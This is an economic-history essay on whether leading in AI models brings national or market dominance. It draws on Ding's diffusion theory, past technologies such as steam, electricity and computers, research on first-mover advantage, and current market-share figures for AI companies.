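**Software and cloud computing** are the best case for the claim. Programming is among the tasks that AI does best, and AI companies now account for a noticeable fraction of the American software industry's output, according to Carollo and colleagues. In May 2026, 39.7 percent of American firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 19.8 percent of all firms, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than half of the world's cloud market, and Wang estimates that the United States has about seven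 times China's compute. But American companies led in software and cloud computing long before they led in language models. Those businesses supplied much of the money and many of the data centers behind the models, so the lead in software and cloud computing also helped produce the lead in AI.

**Drug discovery.** AI can suggest which molecules to test, but testing them takes most of the time. In 2022 Google DeepMind released more than 200 million protein structures predicted by its AlphaFold model, free to scientists in every country, so Chinese laboratories could use them as soon as American ones. Rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease, is among the drugs furthest along in development that generative AI helped design. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, began in Baltimore but ran the drug's first efficacy trial in China, on 71 patients. The American drug industry has the richest market and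 large research budgets, but Western companies now license many experimental drugs from Chinese firms. How fast a country can run trials may well matter more here than a six-month lead in chatbots.

**Manufacturing and robots.** The leader in AI models is behind in this sector. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre argue that American companies excel in software but have fallen behind China in physical industries. They describe the use of AI in the economy as a separate race from the one to build the best model, and cite China's "dark factories", which run around the clock without workers.

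China installs about nine times as many industrial robots as the United States, mostly because it has about nine times as many manufacturing workers. China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, or 59 percent of the world total, and the United States almost 38,500, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a release by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR). The IFR calculates that China has 166 robots for every 10,000 factory workers, compared with 307 in the United States. *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (IFR, 2026) reports that China has about 2 million robots in total, which at that density implies about 120 million manufacturing workers. The United States has fewer than 13 million. Each country therefore installs about 30 robots a year for every 10,000 workers.

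China's scale still brings advantages. Chinese robot makers sold 195,000 robots in China in 2025, which gives them plenty of practice and a reason to cut prices. Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and don't need a frontier model, so this figure measures automation more than AI. That could change, since China's plan for 2026–2030 directs AI research toward robots and other physical uses. In the United States, manufacturing is in the lower half of industries for AI use, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

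**Vehicles.** Chinese car factories installed 78,900 robots in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), while American ones installed about 13,500. China has been the largest exporter of cars since 2023, and in 2025 the Chinese company BYD overtook Tesla in sales of battery-electric cars. China's lead comes mostly from cheap batteries, dense supplier networks and years of state support, and very little from language models. AI matters more in driverless taxis, where America's Waymo and China's Baidu both carry paying passengers.

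**Finance.** In the May 2026 census figures, 33.9 percent of American finance and insurance firms used AI, a higher share than in most industries. Better models should help them detect fraud, assess loans and write trading software. But New York's position as a financial center depends mainly on the dollar, deep stock and bond markets, and courts that foreign investors trust. China restricts the movement of money across its borders, and a Chinese bank with the best model would still have to obey those rules. Most people in China were using mobile payment systems built by Chinese companies well before ChatGPT existed.

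**Energy.** China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020 and the United States roughly 200, according to Wang. Much of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which generate electricity only part of the time, so the gap in electricity produced is smaller. China also has 39 nuclear plants under construction, while the United States has none. Wang still thinks the American position in AI has strengthened over the past year, because the American lead in compute is growing. American AI companies have better models and more chips, but they can't count on enough electricity for their data centers. Wang says the Chinese state makes sure its own companies never run short.

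## Which countries gained most from steam, electricity and computers?

The United States has the best AI models, while China has the most factories in which to use AI. Scholars of international relations disagree about which kind of lead makes a country powerful, and most of their evidence comes from steam, electricity and computers.

### Two theories of why countries rise

According to leading-sector theory, countries rise by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. The political scientists George Modelski and William Thompson set it out most fully in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996). They argued that major innovations come in bursts about half a century apart and that a single country produces most of each burst. Britain led in cotton and iron in the late eighteenth century and in railways a few decades later, and the United States led in cars, aircraft and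 electronics in the twentieth. A pioneer has few competitors at first, so it earns very high profits. It can use them to fund a navy that protects its trade and to make loans that tie other countries to it.

Robert Gilpin, another political scientist, held a similar view but paid more attention to how such leads end. Other countries learn the leader's techniques, often from the leader's companies when they invest abroad. The high profits disappear, but the leader still has to pay for its armed forces and foreign commitments. The historian Paul Kennedy, who wrote *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, helped popularize the theory, according to a book review from the IMF (2024).

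Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks leading-sector theory misreads the history. In his diffusion theory, countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, whoever invented it. His 2021 doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, compared the two theories in three historical cases. His 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, added a statistical test.

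If leading sectors drive growth, the biggest gains should come early, while the pioneer still has a near-monopoly, and a few industries should account for most of them. If diffusion drives growth, the gains should come decades later, once ordinary firms have learned to use the technology, and should appear in many industries at around the same time.

The theories also differ on which institutions a country needs. Dominating a new industry takes outstanding scientists, well-funded laboratories and ways to keep secrets, while spreading a general-purpose technology takes a great many competent engineers. Ding calls the education and training that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure".

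*From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review from the Foundation for American Innovation, likens leading-sector theory to a sprint and Ding's diffusion theory to a marathon. The slogan that second place is last place fits leading-sector theory, in which a country that comes second to a breakthrough misses the most profitable years. Under diffusion theory, that country can still end up ahead.

### Britain and the first Industrial Revolution

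Britain invented much of the new machinery and was the first to adopt it widely, so its rise seems to fit both theories. In 1769 James Watt patented his improved steam engine and Richard Arkwright a water-powered spinning frame. According to leading-sector theory, Britain rose mainly because of cotton, which grew within a few decades from a minor trade into the country's largest export.

Ding gives more credit to iron and the machines made from it. British furnaces produced about 70,000 tons of pig iron in 1788 and nearly 700,000 tons in 1830. The iron went into engines, bridges, farm tools, textile machinery and machines that made other machines.

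The timing supports Ding's argument. Britain's productivity hardly grew before 1800, and its growth approached 1 percent a year only after about 1830, when cotton had been booming for half a century. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added almost nothing to the growth of output per worker before 1830. Its largest contribution, about 0.4 percentage points a year, came between 1850 and 1870, more than eighty years after Watt's patent.

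Historians still dispute how widely the early gains spread. Peter Temin found that Britain remained a strong exporter of many manufactured goods besides cotton and iron, which suggests that industries throughout its economy were improving. Crafts and Knick Harley thought that most of the improvement came from a few industries.

Education is a better test of Ding's idea, because France was ahead in formal education. It opened the École Polytechnique, an elite engineering school, in 1794, and French inventors developed chlorine bleaching, a papermaking machine and the Jacquard loom. But Britain had more mechanics who could build, install and repair machines. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), reviewer Daniel Drezner summarizes Ding's explanation that British trade associations supported a large class of engineers and connected them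 with scientists and entrepreneurs.

Ding also cites the mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures for working people. Most opened after 1820, so they may have helped spread the new machinery, but they can't have started the Industrial Revolution.

### How the United States overtook Britain

By Angus Maddison's widely used estimates, American income per person rose from 77 percent of Britain's in 1870 to 108 percent in 1913, while Germany's rose from 58 percent to 74 percent. Yet Germany led the most impressive new science-based industry, synthetic dyes, and its firms made nearly nine-tenths of the world's supply on the eve of the First World War. Britain had lost this industry despite starting it in 1856, when an Englishman, William Perkin, discovered the first commercially successful synthetic dye.

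Ding attributes America's success to machine tools and interchangeable parts. If each part is made to the same measurements for every rifle, any trigger fits any rifle, and workers no longer have to file pieces to fit. Thomas Jefferson saw a French gunsmith, Honoré Blanc, demonstrate the idea in Paris in 1785. American government armories spent decades making it work, and their methods then spread to makers of sewing machines, typewriters, bicycles and eventually cars. In the 1850s the British government bought American machines for its own rifle factory at Enfield. France had the idea early and Britain made many of the best early machine tools, but American industry used both most widely. By about 1907, American industry had roughly twice as much machine power per worker as British or German industry.

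The Morrill Act of 1862 gave American states federal land to pay for colleges that would teach farming and "the mechanic arts". These colleges produced large numbers of mechanical engineers with a common training. The best German technical universities were at least as good as the best American ones, and their research chemists were the best in the world. Ding argues that America's large supply of ordinary engineers did more for its economy as a whole than Germany's strength in research did for Germany's. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, also reviewers in Drezner and colleagues, add that even in chemistry the United States gained by applying basic processes across many industries.

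Stephen Broadberry's research on productivity is a serious problem for this account. He found that American factory workers already produced nearly twice as much as British ones around 1870 and that the ratio changed little before 1914. The American economy as a whole caught up with Britain's mainly because people left farming and services became more productive. Better machine tools may explain why American factories were already ahead, but they can't directly explain much of the overtaking after 1870. Ding's theory could still be right if American railways, offices and shops used general-purpose technologies better than British ones did, but it would then have to cover much more than machine tools.

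### Why factories took forty years to gain from electric motors

Electricity came too late to explain how America overtook Britain. In 1881 Thomas Edison built generating stations in both Manhattan and London, so neither country had much of a head start. Electric motors were driving factory machinery within a couple of years, but by 1900 they still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

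The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* explains that owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and left everything else in place. They saved some fuel, but the machines still had to stand near the shaft, and the whole shaft had to turn even if only one machine was working.

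David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe two later steps. Under "group drive", several motors each turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines. Under "unit drive", every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work followed. Factories could be light single-story buildings because their walls no longer had to support heavy shafts. A fault in one department also didn't stop the others. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concluded that energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same workers and equipment.

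Most owners waited because their old factories still worked, and knocking down a serviceable building to save on belts rarely paid. Power bought from a utility also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914. Electricity's share of factory power then rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929.

The gains were large when they came. For three decades, American manufacturers had increased their output per unit of labor and capital by less than 1 percent a year. Between 1919 and 1929, they increased it by more than 5 percent a year. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main manufacturing groups, and the exception, transport equipment, had already surged in the previous decade. David and Wright compare this pattern to yeast, which makes a whole loaf rise, rather than mushrooms, which pop up here and there. It is some of the best evidence that a general-purpose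 technology can raise productivity in nearly every industry, as believers in the slogan expect of AI.

But electricity was only part of the cause. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose by 50 to 70 percent relative to prices in about a decade. Employers had a strong reason to use labor better, and workers changed jobs less often. Investment was also booming, so companies were building new factories anyway. David and Wright argue that technology alone is not an adequate explanation. A country with the same motors but cheap labor and little investment might have gained much less.

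### Japan's challenge in electronics

Americans invented the transistor, the integrated circuit and the microprocessor. But by the late 1980s, Japanese companies sold about half of the world's semiconductors and most of its memory chips, and they dominated consumer electronics. Leading-sector theory implied that Japan would soon become the leading economic power, and many Americans feared it would.

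Japan came fairly close to the United States. In the first half of the 1990s, its income per person peaked at about 85 percent of America's and its economy reached 71 percent of the size of the American one, according to Ding's reply in Drezner and colleagues. Japan then fell back, while American productivity growth nearly doubled after 1995 as shops, banks and wholesalers learned to use computers.

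Ding attributes this to Japan being better at making electronics than at using them. A Japanese company could lead the world in memory chips while Japanese offices still relied on paper. The gap in computer use between the United States and Japan widened in the 1990s. American universities had set up computer science departments early and trained many people who went to work outside the computer industry, while Japanese universities were slower to do so.

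David Kang, another reviewer, doubts that this is the main reason. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it could have matched the American economy only by being far richer per person. He also blames Japan's failure to reform. Its economy grew by only about 1 percent a year from 1990 to 2019, and if it had grown by 3 percent, it would have reached about $11 trillion instead of $6.2 trillion. Ding answers that he measures power by size and efficiency combined, and that Japan was a real challenger by that measure.

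Kang's point about size is hard to dismiss. Japan's stock and land prices also collapsed around 1990, leaving its banks with bad loans for a decade. Slow computerization probably held Japan back, but it would have had trouble overtaking America even if every office worker had had a computer.

China is a different case because it has about four times America's population. Kang notes that China could match the American economy with a quarter of America's income per person. Ding replies that a large population also costs a lot to look after and police, and that China's economy is now about 65 percent the size of America's, a smaller share than Japan's at its peak. He expects the United States to do better at spreading AI because it has a broader base of people with the right skills.

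### How far to trust the three cases

Three cases are very few, and they don't all test the same thing. In Britain's case and in the computer revolution, the country that made the key inventions also gained most from spreading them. Only the United States before 1914 clearly overtook a leader by making wider use of technologies that came partly from abroad. So the history is good reason to think that using a technology matters, but much weaker evidence that a country can neglect invention and still gain most.

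The answer also depends on how overtaking is measured. Ding wrote in the abstract of his thesis that both America and Germany overtook Britain, but his later work treats Germany as a country whose lead in chemicals failed to make it the economic leader. Both descriptions are defensible, because by 1913 Germany's total output was about the same as Britain's or somewhat larger, while its income per person was still a quarter lower. Leading-sector theory fits the evidence better if Germany counts as a success. America's total output passed Britain's in the early 1870s, but its income per person did so only after 1900, so the choice of measure also affects which decades a historian would search for causes.

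Ding also has some freedom in choosing the technology. He could credit steam, iron or the factory system for Britain's rise, and machine tools or electricity for America's. In 1999, David and Wright worried that lists of general-purpose technologies had grown so long that the idea might be "getting out of hand." Drezner objects that nobody can use the theory to plan unless they can recognize such a technology in advance. Ding replies that researchers can at least try, for example by counting how many fields of technology have patents that mention a given one. AI would surely pass that test, so the objection matters more for the theory in general than for applying it to AI.

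Ding also ran a statistical test that included countries other than the great powers. He found that countries that train software engineers better tend to use computers more widely. This supports his theory's claim that skills help a technology to spread, but it doesn't test the claim that wider use lets one great power overtake another.

Wei and Solingen make the related point that Ding doesn't specify in advance which kinds of schools and colleges work, which makes it easy to infer that a country's institutions were good just because a technology spread there. Ding concedes this. He says the institutions have changed in form, from evening lectures to computer science degrees, but still serve to widen the pool of engineers.

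Wealth may be as much a cause of technology adoption as a result of it, because a rich country can afford more machines and better schools. International rivalry can also speed adoption. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad (2021) studied two centuries of data and found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated in a few states. They attribute this to governments pushing adoption because they fear attack or coercion. If they are right, the claim that second place is last place could make countries adopt AI faster even if it is false.

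### Late arrival and shallow use

Economists have studied the spread of technology across far more countries than Ding did. Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covered 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017) covered 25 technologies in 139 countries and measured separately how late a technology arrived and how much people used it after that.

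The researchers often had no record of when a technology first arrived in a country, so they estimated the date from how its use grew. Use of a new technology typically grows very fast at first, and then growth slows. If two countries are otherwise alike and growth is slowing more sharply in one of them, that country probably started later. The method is imprecise. For modern mail, it dates adoption in the earliest tenth of countries to at least five years before the invention.

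The table shows how many years after invention a tenth, half and nine-tenths of countries had adopted some of these technologies. The last column compares the average country's use of each one with that of Western countries, after allowing for differences in income.

| Technology | A tenth of countries | Half | Nine-tenths | Depth of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 21 years | 107 | 180 | 75% |
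| Railway freight | 12 | 79 | 114 | 72% |
| Electricity | 16 | 49 | 71 | 48% |
| Cars | 6 | 33 | 65 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 11 | 14 | 17 | 55% |
| Internet | 3 | 7 | 9 | 47% |

Delays in adopting new technologies have shrunk. The slowest countries started using railway freight about a century after the fastest, but the gap for the internet was only about six years. Even so, people in the average country still use the internet only about half as much as people in Western countries do. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* extended the study to 31 technologies and found similar results, with an average delay of 41 years and depth of use in developing economies at 53 percent of the level in advanced ones.

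The average delay in Comin and Mestieri's data is 42 years. If the richest countries grow by 2 percent a year, a country that gets every new technology 42 years late has about 44 percent of their income, while one that is six years late has 89 percent.

Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in the spread of technology account for about three-quarters of this widening of the gap. In the nineteenth century, much of the widening occurred because new technologies reached poorer countries late. In the twentieth, poorer countries got new technologies sooner but used them less intensively than rich countries did, and the gap kept growing.

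*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries rank in much the same order for one technology as for another. That suggests that how much a country uses a technology depends more on the country than on the particular invention. The paper doesn't claim to explain why some countries use technology less. The reason could be a shortage of roads, credit or skills, or powerful groups that block it. A country that made good use of electricity and computers will probably make good use of AI, whether or not it has the best model.

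### Britain and the countries without industry

The best historical evidence for the slogan is what industrial countries did to countries that had not industrialized. In the First Opium War of 1839–42, Britain attacked China after Chinese officials destroyed British merchants' opium. China's economy was several times larger than Britain's, but British steamships could travel against the wind and tow warships up rivers. One of them, the iron-hulled *Nemesis*, could fight in shallow waters where the Chinese had thought themselves safe. Fewer than a hundred British soldiers and sailors died in battle, while many thousands of Chinese died. China had to hand over Hong Kong, open five ports to British trade and pay 21 million silver dollars.

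Industrial power did similar damage in peacetime. In the eighteenth century, Indian weavers sold cotton cloth all over the world. Lancashire's mills then took their foreign customers and later many of their domestic ones, and Britain, which ruled much of India, made sure that tariffs didn't keep British cloth out. Observer Research Foundation's *General Purpose Technology And The Dominance Of Nations* (2025) credits steam with helping Britain build its trade networks and expand its colonial power. It also attributes the Ottoman Empire's relative decline partly to its failure to adopt the printing press.

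The countries that came second to Britain, which did not include China or India, did very well. In 1844, the United States and France each got a treaty with China that gave them most of the trading rights Britain had won in the Opium War, without fighting for them. Belgium, the first country on the European continent to industrialize, later took a huge colony in the Congo.

The historian Paul Bairoch estimated each country's industrial output per person. The table below shows his estimates, with Britain in 1900 set to 100. The figures for Asia before 1860 are little more than informed guesses.

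| | 1800 | 1860 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 16 | 64 | 115 |
| United States | 9 | 21 | 126 |
| Belgium | 10 | 28 | 88 |
| Germany | 8 | 15 | 85 |
| Japan | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| China | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| India | 6 | 3 | 2 |

The claim that second place is last place came closest to being true around 1860. Britain's industrial output per person was then more than twice that of Belgium, which was second, and three times that of the United States, but Belgium's was still seven times China's. Incomes differed less than industrial output, and in 1870 the average income in Belgium was about 84 percent of Britain's. By 1913 the United States was ahead, Belgium and Germany had closed most of the gap, and China and India were further behind than ever.

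Britain tried to stop its technology from spreading by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. But Samuel Slater, who had learned the cotton business in an English mill, memorized the designs and sailed for America in 1789. Another Englishman, William Cockerill, was building textile machines in Belgium by about 1800. One such person could help a country a great deal if it already had workshops and capital.

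Japan shows that a late start wasn't always fatal. In 1853 American warships, some of them steam-powered, arrived to demand that it open its ports, and Japan had nothing to match them. It began to industrialize in earnest after 1868, and defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. The table shows that in 1913 it still had less than a fifth of Britain's industry per person, but it had escaped China's fate and begun to build its own empire.

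Britain had a very large technological advantage over most of the world for decades, yet this did not turn second place into last. The second adopters may have been lucky, because Britain was content to trade with Belgium and the United States and made no serious attempt to use force to stop them from industrializing. This history therefore can't rule out that a more ruthless leader could hold others back.

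### Does AI spread too fast for the comparison?

AI reaches new countries much sooner than electric motors or even the internet did. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people in much of the world could use it at once. It wasn't officially available in China, but the Chinese company Baidu presented a rival the following March and opened it to the public in August. That was a delay of four to nine months, while the internet took six years to reach the average country.

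Deep use of AI may not speed up as much. David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* defended the comparison between electrification and computerization against sceptics. The comparison holds partly because companies had to reorganize their work in both cases. Companies can rent AI by the month and don't need new single-storey buildings to use it, so one of the main causes of electrification's forty-year delay doesn't apply. But they still have to clean up their data, retrain people and redesign jobs.

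AI might also help with its own adoption, for example by writing the software that connects it to a company's old systems. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is unique because it could replace workers quickly and drive its own spread. No earlier general-purpose technology could drive its own spread. With electric motors, for example, people had to redesign the factories.

When a technology spreads faster, the country in second place gets it sooner but has less time to catch up before the gains arrive. If companies take forty years to learn to use AI well, as they did with electric motors, a country that is nine months late misses about 2 percent of that period. If they take five years, it misses 15 percent. The late country would still be far ahead of one that took decades to start, but the history of steam and electricity would be a less reliable guide to how much the delay had hurt it.

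## Do industries built on a new technology end up with one winner?

A delay of a few months does lasting harm if customers settle on the first good supplier and never leave. Some industries have worked roughly like that. Google handles about nine in ten of the world's web searches, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. But no company dominates the world market for electrical equipment, and the leading country in memory chips has changed twice.

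### What concentrates a market

Scale is the simplest reason an industry can end up with one winner. If a program costs $1 billion to write, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while a rival with 10 million customers has to recover $100. The bigger company can charge less and still make more money.

Companies also learn by doing. In many kinds of manufacturing, the cost of each unit falls by roughly a fifth whenever a company's total past output doubles. A company that has made eight times as many units as its rival has doubled its output three more times, so its unit costs are about half as high (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The real gap is often smaller because rivals pick up some of the know-how. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, cite a study of 39 chemical industries in which followers were able to enter late despite steep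 learning curves.

Network effects make a product more valuable as more people use it. A telephone is useless if nobody else has one. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, gives the example of railway gauges (the distance between the rails). A gauge is more useful to a railway if connecting lines use it too.

Finally, customers may find it expensive to leave. A company that changes its accounting software has to retrain staff, convert old records and replace other programs that worked with the old software. Standards can raise or lower these switching costs. A Canon cartridge doesn't fit an HP printer, so HP printer owners keep buying from HP, but any maker's light bulb fits a standard socket.

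Scale and learning favor big companies, though there may be room for several of them. Network effects and switching costs can protect one company even after a rival makes a better product.

### How a small early lead can lock in

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how luck can decide such a market. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagined two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each makes one permanent choice. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology improves as more people adopt it.

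Suppose that buyers who prefer A start out valuing it at 10 and B at 8, and that every sale of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. For these buyers,

value of A = 10 + 0.1 × (past sales of A)

value of B = 8 + 0.1 × (past sales of B)

If B gets 21 sales ahead, its extra improvement is worth 2.1, which outweighs the natural preference of 2 among buyers who favor A. Everyone then buys B, so its lead grows with every sale. The same happens in A's favor if A gets 21 ahead.

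Until then, each buyer is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. The lead is certain to reach one of the two limits eventually, after about 440 sales on average with these numbers. Each technology starts with a 50 percent chance of taking all later sales. If A gets 10 sales ahead, its chance rises to 74 percent, even though A is not inherently better than B and its lead came from the order in which buyers arrived.

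Arthur thought gasoline engines might have beaten steam in cars this way, since they gained a small edge between about 1896 and 1898 and steam never caught up. His other well-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which an inventor arranged in 1873 to stop typewriter keys from jamming. Arthur repeated a report that the rival Dvorak layout is 35 percent faster, but the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later argued that the evidence for Dvorak was poor. If they are right, QWERTY is still an example of one standard taking nearly the whole market, but not of a worse standard beating a better one.

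In the same model, competing technologies can also share a market. If a technology gets more expensive as more people adopt it, buyers shift toward whichever one has fewer users. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive this way because the best dam sites are used first. Both technologies can also survive if they stop improving after a while. Customers may also have different needs. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market until the 1920s because one worked faster while the other could handle more grades of cotton.

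Arthur's model leaves out price-setting and switching, which both matter a great deal for AI. Nobody in the model sets prices, so a rich company can't win back the market by selling at a loss for a year. Buyers also can't switch after they choose. If they could all reconsider every month, a technology would stay shut out only if it were far enough behind in quality, not just in past sales.

### How pioneers have done

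A first-mover advantage is a gain that comes from being first and could not be obtained by a later entrant of equal skill. Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery popularized the term in their 1988 paper *First-Mover Advantages*, but they have spent much of the time since warning people about it. They accept that a pioneer can benefit by keeping its technology to itself, by taking scarce resources first, or through switching costs and network effects. They also list reasons to enter later. A follower can copy the pioneer's research, sell to customers the pioneer has already educated, and wait until it is clear which design works. It may also adapt better to the next technology, because it has no old factories or products to protect.

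Copying is usually cheaper than inventing. In research from the early 1980s that Lieberman and Montgomery cite, imitators duplicated patented innovations for about 65 percent of the pioneer's costs, and duplicated 60 percent of them within four years. A study of 46 major innovations found that rivals also became quicker to enter the market, taking nearly 33 years around 1900 but only 3.4 years by 1967–86.

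Even so, studies have often found that pioneers sell more than followers. Among money market funds, which are easy to imitate, the first entrant had an average market share of 29.2 percent, the second 19.2 percent and the third 5.7 percent. The second entrant's share was about two-thirds of the pioneer's and more than three times the third's.

Many of these studies leave out pioneers that went bankrupt, which is a serious flaw. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, tried to fix this by reading what journalists and historians wrote while each market was young. They used 450 articles and 125 books to study 50 kinds of product, 36 of them in detail. In the 1960s, for example, a financial magazine called Howard Johnson's, not McDonald's, the most fabulous success story in restaurant chains. A researcher who asked the surviving companies decades later might never have heard of Howard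 Johnson's.

In the 36 detailed cases, 47 percent of pioneers had failed, meaning their original brand was no longer sold in that market. The average pioneer's market share in 1990 was 10 percent, counting failures as zero, or 19 percent among survivors. Only four of the 36, or 11 percent, still led their markets. Chux sold disposable diapers eleven years before Pampers, and a small company called MITS sold personal computers six years before IBM.

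Companies that led once a market had started to grow quickly did much better than pioneers, even though they entered 13 years later on average. Only 8 percent failed, their average market share was 28 percent, and more than half still led their markets. The comparison is a bit unfair to pioneers, since Golder and Tellis picked these companies partly because they had already succeeded. It still suggests that leading when customers arrive in large numbers matters more than being first.

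These results depend on how researchers define a market. Golder and Tellis counted Xerox as a late entrant in copying machines, while Lieberman and Montgomery say it pioneered plain-paper copiers, which they consider a separate market. Counting Xerox as a pioneer would raise the share of pioneers that still led from 11 to only 14 percent, but the same argument could be made about other cases.

Lieberman now believes that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip*. The article also describes research finding that first movers have better chances when the market and the technology change slowly. European phone companies that were first with 2G networks, for example, lost their advantage in market share and profit when 3G arrived.

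### Four industries that went different ways

**Electrical equipment** had large economies of scale but never had one winner. The United States had General Electric and Westinghouse, Germany had Siemens and AEG, Switzerland had Brown Boveri, and Japan had Hitachi and the companies that became Toshiba. AEG began in 1883 as a licensee of Thomas Edison's patents and became a major competitor. Utilities and state railways often preferred domestic suppliers. Different places also settled on different standards. In the 1890s, Tokyo bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles a second and Osaka bought American ones that ran at 60, and Japan still has both systems.

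**Memory chips** had several leaders in turn. Intel released the first widely sold DRAM, the modern type of memory chip, in 1970. Japanese companies overtook the Americans in the 1980s, and Intel left the business in 1985. By the early 1990s, South Korea's Samsung was the largest maker. Memory chips from different companies do the same job, so buyers have little reason to stay with one supplier. But every new generation needs a more expensive factory, which pushes weaker companies out. Samsung needed a lot of outside money to get started. It then earned high profits at the start of each generation, before rivals caught up, and used them to be early with the next. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, now make roughly nine-tenths of these chips.

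**Operating systems and search engines** are the best examples of winner-take-most markets. Developers wrote programs for Microsoft's Windows because it had the most users, and people bought Windows because it had the most programs. By about 2000 it ran on more than 90 percent of personal computers. Yet Microsoft had bought its first operating system, DOS, from another company, and it failed to gain a similar lead in smartphones. Google also came after several other search engines, but it had better results. It has since spent heavily to protect its position, including about $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Still, Baidu is the most popular search engine in China, and Yandex is the most popular in Russia.

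**Lithography machines**, which use light to print circuits on silicon, went from several sellers to one. The American company GCA sold the first machines of the modern type in 1978, and Japan's Nikon and Canon overtook it in the 1980s. ASML, founded in 1984, passed them both about twenty years later. It then spent many years and billions of euros on extreme ultraviolet light, which prints finer circuits, while Nikon and Canon gave up. A rival would have to match both ASML's technology and its suppliers, such as Germany's Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. Being first was risky in this industry too. A lithography study cited by Lieberman and Montgomery found that the first companies to move to a new generation failed if other suppliers' masks and light-sensitive coatings were not ready.

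ASML's case partly supports the claim that second place is last place, since the runner-up in extreme ultraviolet machines sells none. But this outcome required a product that is extraordinarily difficult to make and has only about half a dozen customers, and ASML had started far behind.

### Is one company winning in AI?

Which company leads in AI depends on the measure. The table compares the three largest American sellers of AI models. Most of the spending in the top two rows is on models used through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send work to a model.

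| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies' API spending, 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Large companies' API spending, 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| American firms paying through Ramp, May 2026 | 41% | 39% | not given |
| Main platform for AI agents at 162 large companies, August 2026 | 11% | 33% | 24% |

The spending figures, which come from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report by an investor in Anthropic, are the best sign that AI could become a winner-take-most market. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. For these three companies, the total rose from 2,770 to 4,067 in a year, and American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. But the leader has also changed. In the same investor's earlier figures, OpenAI, which is now second, had about half of this spending in 2023,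 and Anthropic had about an eighth.

Data from Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, show a closer contest. Anthropic took the lead in May, but OpenAI was catching up by August, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026). OpenAI leads among consumers, but ChatGPT's market share fell below 50 percent for the first time in June, according to Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026), and more people are choosing Google's Gemini.

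**Scale** is probably the strongest reason to expect few winners in AI. Menlo Ventures estimates that companies spend $1.70 on using AI for every dollar that goes into developing models. Development is therefore a fixed cost equal to nearly 60 percent of the revenue from use, and a seller with few customers can't cover it. But answering each request takes computing power, so serving another customer costs much more than copying a program. The market seems to have room for at least three or four very large companies, as in memory chips.

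**Learning by doing** helps in AI as well. A company can see where its models fail and fix those problems in the next version. But researchers change jobs, companies publish some of their methods, and competitors can train on a model's outputs, so they soon pick up much of what the company has learned.

**Network effects** are weak so far. A lawyer who asks a model to check a contract gains almost nothing when another lawyer does the same. Developers may build more tools for a popular model, but most of these tools also work with rival models.

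**Switching costs** are low for simple uses and may be rising for agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Many AI companies accept requests in nearly the same format, so a programmer can sometimes change models by editing a line or two. OpenRouter, a marketplace, sells access to models from dozens of developers through one API. In its 2025 data, the investor Tomasz Tunguz found that most models lose 60 to 70 percent of their users within a month (Tunguz, 2025). Some of those users will have moved to a newer model from the same company, so the figure overstates how often companies lose customers. In July, *The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026) reported that a frontier model stays on top for about 41 days.

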